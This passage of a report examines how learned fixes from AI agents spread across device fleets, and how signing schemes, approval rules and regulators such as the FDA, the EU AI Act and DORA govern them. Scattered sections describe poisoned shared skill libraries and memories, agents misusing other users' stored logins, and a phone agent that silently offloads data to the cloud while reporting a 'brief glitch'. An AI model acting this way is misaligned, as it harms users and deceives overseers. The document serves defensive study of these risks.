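An agent's right to refuse a shared change should come with a duty to report the refusal and the reason. England's NHS trusts had a good deal of autonomy before WannaCry, and the Department of Health could not tell which of them had installed the patch. The operator should also be able to overrule a refusal when a patch is urgent, since the agent may have a bad reason for refusing, or an attacker may control it and want to keep the flaw open.

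Automatic promotion is the fastest way to reach the other 299 people who need the repair. SkillClaw promotes skill edits to every user without a person's approval, but a company could set much tighter limits. It might automatically promote a fix only if it changes one setting, saves the old value, runs only where the detection script finds the cause, and reaches at most 500 laptops a day. People could then consider the limits carefully once instead of judging thousands of fixes in a hurry. Qin and colleagues make a similar division for robots, where new versions of an existing skill go through automatic trials, while adding a skill or changing the robot's rules is a separate, explicit operation.

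Limits exclude only the dangers that somebody thought of. A script that pointed the VPN program to an attacker's DNS server would meet all four conditions above. The company would need a fifth condition, that the new address must be on its own list of servers, and it still couldn't be sure that five were enough.

A company can combine the arrangements. Narrow, reversible fixes could go out automatically, a person could approve all other changes, and agents could refuse either kind. Any change to the limits should need a person's approval, because limits do little to restrict an agent that can widen them by itself.

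### What IT staff would let an agent do alone

Many system administrators seem to make a similar distinction, trusting AI to assess and schedule patches but not to deploy them unsupervised. Action1 (2026), which sells software for managing and patching devices, surveyed more than 1,000 administrators and found that 51% would trust AI to assess how serious a patch was and 47% to schedule updates. Only 17% would let it "independently decide when to patch production servers", and 11% would let it override the organisation's patching policy. Kiteworks' *Sysadmins Limit AI Autonomy in Production Systems*, a blog post by a company that sells access controls, adds that 14% would let AI deploy patches to production systems unsupervised, while 53% would require supervision.

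Other surveys give very different figures, partly because their questions differ. In a survey by the security company Darktrace (*Chapter 3*), 14% of security professionals said they let AI take some corrective actions independently, and 70% said it can act with human approval. But Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and that only 49% can audit every action. "Act" could include anything from looking up a log entry to reconfiguring a server.

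Two sources report the same survey result differently. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. The headline of the sponsor's press release, reprinted as Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), is that 77% "require" approval. This is a stronger claim, because a company that hesitates may still let AI act without approval.

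Attitudes may also be changing. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's own surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% either allowed certain production changes on the results of automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop is large for one month, so a different mix of respondents may explain some of it.

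Fleet's survey of more than 250 people who manage Apple devices is the closest to the laptop example. Sugue (2026) reports in *Mac admins use AI code in production, rollback lags* that 86% of them let AI-written output reach production devices after some form of review, and 43% need more than a day to roll back a bad change. A quick review could miss a fault, which could then stay on the fleet for a day or longer. According to DZone, 43% of IT leaders surveyed by Automox, another device-management company, named automatic rollback as a condition for giving up control, and 41% named approval for critical devices.

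These surveys mostly cover patches and production changes in general, not the spread of a fix that an agent learned on one device. Several sponsors sell the controls respondents say they want. The answers are evidence of what staff would accept, which may differ from what is safe. But Pogorelec reports that the specialists who run these systems favour supervision more than their leaders do, and the specialists probably know more about what can go wrong.

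### Why contributions need control

An attacker can reach many users through one entry in a shared library. Experiments have shown that malicious entries in shared memories and skill libraries can change how other users' agents behave. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes harmful content spreading from one agent to others through shared stores and files. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents have a common memory, an attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) cites tests on 327 company skills in which libraries without defences widely admitted malicious skills.

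Public skill libraries already have this problem. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a study of 31,132 skills in which about one in four had a pattern associated with security flaws and one in twenty appeared to be malicious. The true rates may be lower, because *Context Matters* (2026) notes that false alarms could partly explain the high rates from automatic scanners.

Fewer strangers can contribute to a company's private library, but the company's agents can still submit advice that strangers wrote. An agent on a laptop might find a web page that recommends turning off the VPN's certificate check, follow the advice, see the VPN connect and submit the change as a successful repair. The library would then contain a harmful entry even though nobody had broken into the laptop.

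### Signatures, separate approval and limits on influence

A provenance record, which lists where a fix came from and who changed and approved it, can be false. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found complete records when the agents controlling devices in a test home cooperated, but the message system also accepted commands sent under a false sender name. Digital signatures prevent such forgery as long as the signing keys stay secret.

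The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software securely, limits the damage if an attacker steals some of the keys. It divides the signing between four roles:

- The root keys, which the operator keeps offline, establish which other keys devices should trust.
- The targets keys sign a list of approved files, with a cryptographic hash of each.
- The snapshot key signs a record of which lists belong together, so an attacker can't mix old and new ones.
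- The timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of what is current, so a device can notice if someone is withholding updates.

The operator can require several signatures for one role, such as two out of three. Devices also reject any list older than one they have already seen, which stops an attacker from bringing back a version with a known flaw. To roll back a file, the company has to sign a new list that contains the old version.

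Uptane adapts this design to vehicles, where the right software depends on the parts in each car. One repository holds the software the maker has approved, signed with offline keys. A second, called the director, is online and chooses software for each vehicle after checking what is already installed. The vehicle's main computer installs an update only if the two repositories agree. An attacker who took over the director could install only software the maker had approved, though possibly in a combination that didn't work.

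In the same way, a company could separate approving a fix from choosing which laptops receive it. The person who approves the VPN script would sign both the script and its scope, and the distribution service could send the script only to laptops within that scope. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already defines a skill as including the conditions under which it applies. If the signature covers those conditions, nobody can extend the script to the branch office without a new approval.

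Signatures show who approved a file, but not whether it is safe. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, came from CrowdStrike itself. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the skill library ClawHub, makes the same point about signed provenance. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that library operators state exactly what a review established, since users may assume that a scanned skill is trustworthy.

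Another protection is version pinning, in which a device keeps a specified version until someone chooses another. *SoK* (2026) recommends it so that a compromised update can't reach everyone automatically. Pinning also delays good fixes until someone selects them, so it suits skills that rarely need urgent changes.

Limiting how many skills each contributor can submit could also greatly reduce the number of malicious ones. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced 569 of them to just two accounts. A limit of ten skills per account would have left at most 154, although the attackers could have responded by opening more accounts. Opening extra accounts is harder in a company that issues one identity to each laptop.

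The company should also limit how much one laptop's reports count. If promotion required 20 successful trials and any laptop could report them, one compromised laptop could supply all 20. If the central service instead picked 20 laptops at random, an attacker who controlled 50 of the 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of controlling at least one of those picked, and almost no chance of controlling most of them. But a fix for a rare type of laptop may never get 20 trials, so an administrator would have to review it individually.

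### What a repair record reveals about its user

The evidence for a fix can expose sensitive data. A full record of the VPN repair might include the user's name, the websites they tried to open and a password that the agent typed into a command. Uploading the record helps the reviewer, but other people and agents may then find this data.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this risk with a memory containing 763 past logins from different users. The memory returned somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, though the agents rarely used these logins. But when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's, seven agents used it in 80% to 94% of runs, and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. Naming the owner beside each login cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one. However, notes tying logins to their owners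 reduced the number of successful tasks by three to five per model when the memory contained no misleading logins.

Giving each user a separate memory would prevent these mix-ups, but it would also stop agents from learning from each other. A compromise is to share the lesson and keep the record private. For the VPN repair, agents could share the program's version, the operating system, the office, the old and new DNS entries and the result. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a similar division for audit records, with basic information widely available to auditors and the full contents available only for investigating incidents.

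Leaving too much out of a report would make the evidence less useful. For example, nobody could tell that all the failures came from one office if the reports didn't name it. But naming an office of three people nearly identifies the user. The company could group small offices together in routine reports and let an investigator look up the exact office when failures cluster.

Keeping the full record on the device is safer only if it stays there. When Zhan and colleagues gave an agent on a phone more data than its local model could handle, the software sent the work to a cloud service. It did not notify the user, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch".

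### A risk limit for the whole fleet

Approving fixes one at a time doesn't control how much risk the fleet takes in total. Kaptein and colleagues propose an overall limit. Before an agent acts, a central program estimates the probability that the action will break each of the organisation's rules, given what the agent has already done. The history matters because reading a customer database may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but doing one after the other can leak data. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the program combines them as

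v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

This is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, assuming the violations are independent. If two rules cover the same danger, the formula partly counts it twice.

Suppose the VPN repair has a one in 10,000 chance of weakening a security setting and the same chance of sending private data outside the company. Then v = 1 − 0.9999 × 0.9999, or about 0.0002. The program can allow the action, pause it for approval or block it. The last score in each task counts towards a fleet-wide total, and the expected total must not exceed a budget B. Blocking every task would satisfy this limit, so the aim is to complete as much useful work as possible within it.

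Kaptein and colleagues give the example of B = 0.1, meaning the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. If 300 laptops run the VPN repair at once, they use 0.06 of the 0.1 budget. All 10,000 would use 2.0, which is twenty times the budget. At most 500 could run it at once.

The budget therefore requires a staged release, but it doesn't limit the total harm. Twenty batches of 500 would each stay within the budget and together produce two expected violations. The reduction in harm comes from stopping between batches to check the results.

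The proposal is a framework without experiments, and two of its authors work at Kyvvu, a company that is building such a program. Kyvvu's scores are currently ratings of seriousness, because nobody has enough labelled records to turn them into reliable probabilities. The framework also has no rule for which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. Where regulation requires guarantees, Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking all agents if the central program is unavailable. On a laptop that has lost its connection, this would block the repair that could restore the connection.

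### When identical laptops fail together

An expected value also doesn't show how the violations are distributed. A 10% chance that one laptop breaks a rule and a one in 100,000 chance that all 10,000 break it at once both use up a budget of 0.1 expected violations. Sharing one fix across the fleet makes the second outcome more likely, because any flaw in the fix is then on every laptop.

Daniel Geer and six other security specialists made this argument about software in general in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They warned that the dominance of Windows had created a monoculture, in which an attack that worked on one computer would work on most of the others, and called for more variety. The CrowdStrike failure shows that this kind of risk exists even without an attacker.

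Suppose each repair script has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that disables every laptop it runs on. A company that uses one script for its whole fleet of 10,000 laptops has a 1% chance of losing them all. If it used ten independently written scripts on 1,000 laptops each, it would have a 9.6% chance of losing at least one group but almost no chance of losing all ten. The expected loss is 100 laptops either way.

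Critics of the monoculture argument reply that variety creates more work and can weaken security. Staff have to learn, patch and monitor every version, and an attacker may need only the weakest one to enter the network. Each version also gets less testing. If the company divides a pilot of 300 laptops between ten scripts and sees no failures, each script's failure rate could still plausibly be nearly 10%, compared with 1% if all 300 laptops ran the same script. The assumption that the ten scripts have equally small chances of a flaw may therefore be too generous.

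Independent authors also make some of the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million test cases, versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Agents that run the same language model probably have even more in common than those programmers did. Letting the agent on each laptop write its own VPN repair could therefore produce 300 scripts to maintain and still leave the fleet with a common flaw.

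A cheaper protection is to delay the fix on a few laptops in every office. If 5% of the fleet kept the old version for two weeks, the company would still have 500 working laptops if the fix disabled the rest. The delay is unsuitable for an urgent security patch, which those laptops need as much as the others. The company's recovery tool also shouldn't depend on anything the fix changes, or it may fail along with the laptops.

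## What regulators require when a product changes after release

A company can set its own rules for changing its office laptops, but the maker of a ventilator or a car often can't do the same for its product, because it needs a regulator's approval to sell it. That approval covers the product as it was when it was approved. If the product's behaviour later changes through learning, the maker has to know whether the approval still holds, and whether a change that suits one hospital is allowed at others.

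The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has addressed this question in the most detail. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated submissions by asking FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the December 2024 edition in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, show that it keeps the earlier edition's main distinctions, decision chart and six worked examples. The guidance is not binding, and plans are optional.

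### A plan for changes that don't exist yet

As FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out, a plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. For each one, it states whether software or a person will carry it out, how often to expect it, and whether it will be the same on every device (global) or differ between sites or patients (local). For a local change, the manufacturer also describes the local conditions that justify it.
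2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The pass marks are fixed in advance, and a change that misses them stays unreleased.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing with the original catches small losses that add up over several versions, which Qin and colleagues' test for robot skills could miss.

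A manufacturer can release a change without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer followed the protocol, including the pass marks. It keeps a record of the change. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply, and FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the earlier edition, explains that some such changes still need no submission. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer departed from the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Changing the plan itself usually requires one too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having its devices seized.

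### A global change and a local change

FDA's example of a patient monitor can illustrate a global change. The monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms while keeping the share of emergencies it detects within a set margin of the original model's, though FDA leaves the numbers blank.

Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 points. The maker must then show that the new model detects at least 88%. If the new model detects 360 of 400 test emergencies, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87.1% to 92.9%, so it fails because the rate may be below 88%. If it detects 900 of 1,000, the range is 88.1% to 91.9%. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, it passes and the maker can update every monitor.

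The overall detection rate can stay the same while detection gets worse at some hospitals. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 emergencies come from small hospitals, where the original detected 45 and the new model detects 30. If the new model detects 870 of the other 950, the total is still 900. FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they need to test, so a good plan would give small hospitals their own pass mark. But 50 emergencies are far too few to check a 2-point margin, since a model that detected 45 of them could have a true detection rate about 8 points below the observed 90%.

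In a variation on this example, the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't include this ability, so the maker needs a new submission before advertising it, even though the change is an improvement.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes similar tests of a real update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Under the update's plan, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. The maker tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training, and checked that it performed no worse than before in subgroups of patients.

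FDA's example of a local adaptation is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters. The maker retrains the model for patients with a particular condition, aiming for more consistent recommendations at each site. The maker checks the retrained model against patients' outcomes and adverse events, installs it only at the sites concerned and updates the instructions there. If the maker has to replace the planned method for deciding which settings were correct, it needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the retraining.

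A local change is harder to test because one site supplies less data. Suppose the protocol requires 95% confidence that the new settings cause adverse events in fewer than 5% of patients. Even with no events, the hospital would need 59 patients, which would take about two and a half years if it treats two eligible patients a month. Pooling patients from several hospitals would be quicker, but the result would be weaker evidence about this one. FDA also recommends that test data generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. Such data are useful for checking whether a model works elsewhere, but they are poorly suited to testing a model meant for one hospital.

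The ventilator example doesn't cover the case where a device adapts at one hospital and another hospital then wants the same change. To allow that, the plan would have to state what the second hospital must have in common with the first, and how the maker would check this.

### Automatic changes, and how many plans allow them

FDA is willing to consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and its guidance mentions devices that change continuously as they adapt to new data. But FDA regards such plans as more complex, suggests firm limits on what may change, and advises manufacturers to discuss them before applying. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical device regulators, also distinguishes global from local changes and automatic from manual ones.

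According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, devices on the market generally stay locked after authorisation, meaning that they don't change by themselves. *Adaptive AI Medical Devices* (Chen, 2026), a consultant's blog post, claims that no major regulator's change-control rules allow continuous learning. This may be close to current practice, but it is wrong about FDA's text.

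Nobody seems to have published a count of the authorised plans that allow local or automatic changes. Even the total number of plans is uncertain. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 among 168 devices from 2024 alone, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 in radiology from 2025 alone. Those two figures add up to 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so either the studies counted different things or at least one miscounted.

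The radiology study suggests a likely reason: for nine of its 34 devices with plans, FDA's database disagreed with the device's own public summary, and the researchers had to resolve the disagreements by hand. By any of these counts, only a small minority of AI devices have plans. FDA's list held 1,614 authorisations of AI devices in October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

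### The EU AI Act: planned and unplanned changes

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer is an organisation that uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

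A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The new assessment is required even if the modified system stays with its current user, so a provider can't avoid it by keeping a substantial change on one device.

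Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider decided in advance how the system and its performance may change and described this in the technical documentation. This resembles FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. Providers will have to work out how much detail is enough, since "The model will improve with local data" is presumably too vague and the exact new weights can't be listed in advance.

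Under Article 25, anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. Suppose a hospital's own agent adjusts a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. If the system's maker did not plan for the change, and it alters the system's accuracy enough to affect compliance, the hospital takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) adds that the original provider must, where relevant, tell the hospital about known limitations and ways the system can fail.

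Responsibility is less clear if the maker supplied the agent and the hospital only switched it on. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that lawyers have not settled who is accountable when an agent acts without a person in the loop. A contract can assign the cost of an unplanned change, but it can't alter who is legally the provider.

Few of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European medical devices come under the existing device law, which can require an outside review of a significant change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025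 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to that law, and that negotiations were still under way in late August 2026.

Differences in approval rules between regions can make a fleet more varied. A plan approved in the United States has no legal force in Europe or Japan, so Chen expects some makers to update a model every month in the United States and once a year in Europe. A lesson learned on the American version may then not apply to the European one, even if the hospitals, patients and hardware are alike.

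### Too rigid or too loose?

Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome change control plans but consider them too narrow. A plan can include only changes that the manufacturer foresees when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee which changes they will make. The cost of a new assessment also leads many European manufacturers to sell locked models, which can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

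Alexander Chan of Beacon Biosignals, which has two authorised plans for updating software that analyses sleep, told MedTech Dive that the plans are useful because a model without updates may stay tuned to the patients of an earlier decade. In the same article, consultant Ashkon Rasooli said that companies often plan only as far as their next release, and that the FDA usually complains that their proposals lack detail. Low use of the plans is therefore weak evidence that the rules are too rigid. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity, but they also say that the barriers have not been identified.

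The criticism that plans are too loose concerns what happens after approval. The radiology study gave the public summaries of 34 plans an average score of 5 out of 8. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or the decline that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may include both, but a hospital deciding whether to trust an update can't see them. FDA's adverse event reports don't make up for this because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event.

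Another weakness is that, under such a plan, the regulator approves a retraining method before anyone has seen all its results. The same method can give very different results from one run to the next, as it did for Qin and colleagues' robots. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that neither FDA nor the AI Act explicitly calls for a manufacturer to report how often its method fails. The pass marks should stop a bad result, but a manufacturer that retrains repeatedly and tests every attempt on the same data may eventually pass by luck. FDA does ask how the manufacturer will prevent bias when it reuses test data.

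Agents raise a further problem if one language model proposes a change and another judges it. A 2026 FDA discussion paper asks how to evaluate a supervising agent, but leaves open what evidence a change needs if a judge selected it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) finds that FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for validating such a judge, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each change the judge selects. This would be slower than letting the judge decide, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as the agent provides little protection.

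Both criticisms can be right because they concern different adaptations. Retraining a known model on new patients fits a plan well, but there is too little public evidence on monitoring in such cases. A repair that an agent invents for an unexpected fault hardly fits, since the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan could authorise a class of repairs within tight limits, such as restoring a sensor's earlier calibration, but it couldn't list repairs the agent hasn't yet devised.

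Europe may also loosen the rules for software that hospitals make themselves. A hospital can currently use such software under lighter rules if no equivalent is on sale, but can't transfer it to another institution. The European Commission has proposed allowing transfers for reasons such as patient health. Freyer and colleagues object that every medical device serves patient health, so the condition would exclude almost nothing. Software adapted to one hospital could then reach another without the outside review that a commercial product needs.

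### Vehicles: a record of what each update fits

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to road vehicles, and in the EU it has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply it. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, so Waymo could send out its school-bus fix without prior approval.

A vehicle maker needs a certified software update management system, meaning a set of procedures that an authority has assessed. The certificate lasts for up to three years. Before releasing an update, the maker has to:

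1. identify the vehicles it is for, and confirm that it is compatible with the last known configuration of their hardware and software;
2. find out which other systems depend on the one it is changing;
3. determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval (the authority's approval of that model), or adds functions that the model did not have when it was approved;
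4. record the results, so that the authority can inspect them.

If an update to a car's software affects its type approval, the maker may have to get the approval extended first. The regulated software has an identification number that an inspector can read from the car. This number changes when the approval changes but can stay the same for minor new versions, much as in the scheme Qin, Boukhers and colleagues proposed for robots.

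The compatibility record deals with differences between devices more directly than anything in the AI Act. It would have helped with the Azure update that missed one revision of a network card, since engineers would have had to list that revision or exclude the machines that had it. But the record describes the last known configuration, which may be wrong if a garage has since replaced a part. A careful maker would also have each vehicle check its own parts before installing the update, as the Uptane design allows.

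The regulation's definition of an update includes new settings as well as new programs. A maker that sent one car's learned setting to the rest of its fleet would therefore have to treat it as an update, and couldn't use a fast, unchecked route like the one CrowdStrike had for its rule files. A setting that a car's agent changes only on that car is harder to classify, because the regulation was written for updates that a maker issues.

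If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It must also have enough power to finish the update or recover from it. The recovery rule covers only failed installations, so it would not apply to an update that installs correctly but makes the car brake too late. The maker must tell the user about the update beforehand and report afterwards whether it worked. In its guidance, by comparison, the FDA only asks whether a manufacturer will have a rollback plan.

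### Security updates and banks

The rules for medical devices and vehicles are mainly meant to stop harmful changes from spreading, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant more to keep useful changes from being withheld. The Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device, except products with their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027.

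Manufacturers will have to fix security flaws without delay and supply the updates free, normally for at least five years. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically by default, though users must be able to opt out or postpone them. Manufacturers must also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible. An administrator can then install a security fix without accepting new features, which removes one reason for delay.

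Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. But the Act does not require a pilot group or a staged release, so a manufacturer could comply with the duty to act quickly and still disable many of its customers' computers with a rushed update.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Its duties fall on the firm that uses the technology, not the company that sells it. The firm must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to its systems, including changes to security settings. The detailed rules also require it to prepare a way to abandon or reverse a change, and to keep the people who approve changes independent of those who request or carry them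 out.

If a bank's agent repaired the VPN and then approved its own script for 10,000 laptops, it would break the rule on independence. The bank could have a separate team approve the script, or perhaps approve a narrow class of repairs in advance. DORA doesn't specify whether advance approval is enough for a repair that an agent invents later, so a cautious bank would ask its supervisor. Emergency changes can go ahead faster under their own procedure, but the bank has to document and assess them afterwards.

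### Who must show what before a change reaches another device?

| Rules | Who is responsible | What they must show | Evidence about the receiving device |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Manufacturer | The plan lists the change, and it passed the agreed tests | Local conditions for local changes; tests on relevant subgroups |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, or whoever substantially modifies the system | The change was planned in advance, or the system has passed a new assessment if the change was substantial | No separate check for each device |
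| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicle maker | The update is compatible, and any approval it affects is still valid | Last known configuration of the target vehicles |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | The product still meets the security requirements | No separate check for each device |
| DORA | Financial firm | Someone independent approved a tested change, and there is a way back | Whatever the firm's own risk assessment calls for |

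Only the vehicle rules start by requiring makers to identify which devices an update is compatible with, but a compatible update can still do harm. FDA's plans require evidence that the change works on patients, but a test at several sites may miss the one that differs. A maker of hospital robots would learn more by both checking each robot's configuration against a list of compatible configurations and testing performance separately for each type of ward.

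None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how many devices may receive a change at once. A manufacturer with an authorised plan could update all its monitors as soon as the change passed every test, unless the plan required a staged release.

### An agent's fix on an ordinary office computer

Suppose the company with 10,000 laptops makes furniture. Its agent's VPN repair doesn't change a medical device or a vehicle, and the agent is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the companies that sold the VPN program and the agent, but not to a customer changing settings on its own laptops, because the customer isn't putting a product on the market. DORA doesn't apply to furniture makers. The company can therefore send the script to every laptop right away, without showing it to anyone first.

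The same is true of most other things an office agent might learn, including scripts that clear disk space, new printer settings, skills for preparing invoices and memories of which fix worked last time. The exceptions depend on who the company is and what the agent does:

- If the company is a bank, DORA covers the VPN repair in full.
- If the VPN program's maker adopts the repair and sends it to customers, it becomes a product update under the Cyber Resilience Act.
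- If the company provides cloud services or manages other firms' computers, EU rules made under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity require it to have change-management procedures.
- If the agent also assesses employees' performance, that use is high-risk under the AI Act. A lesson it learned about judging employees could then be a substantial modification, while a new DNS entry almost certainly would not.

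General law still applies. European data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, so a company whose agents switched off the VPN's certificate check could be in breach. But this law is mostly enforced after the event, and nobody has to approve the change first.

Companies don't normally have to report a failure to outsiders either. If the new DNS entry cuts off 200 laptops in the branch office for a day and no personal data is affected, the furniture maker has no general duty to report it, so the next company whose agent comes up with the same repair will have no way of knowing that it failed here.
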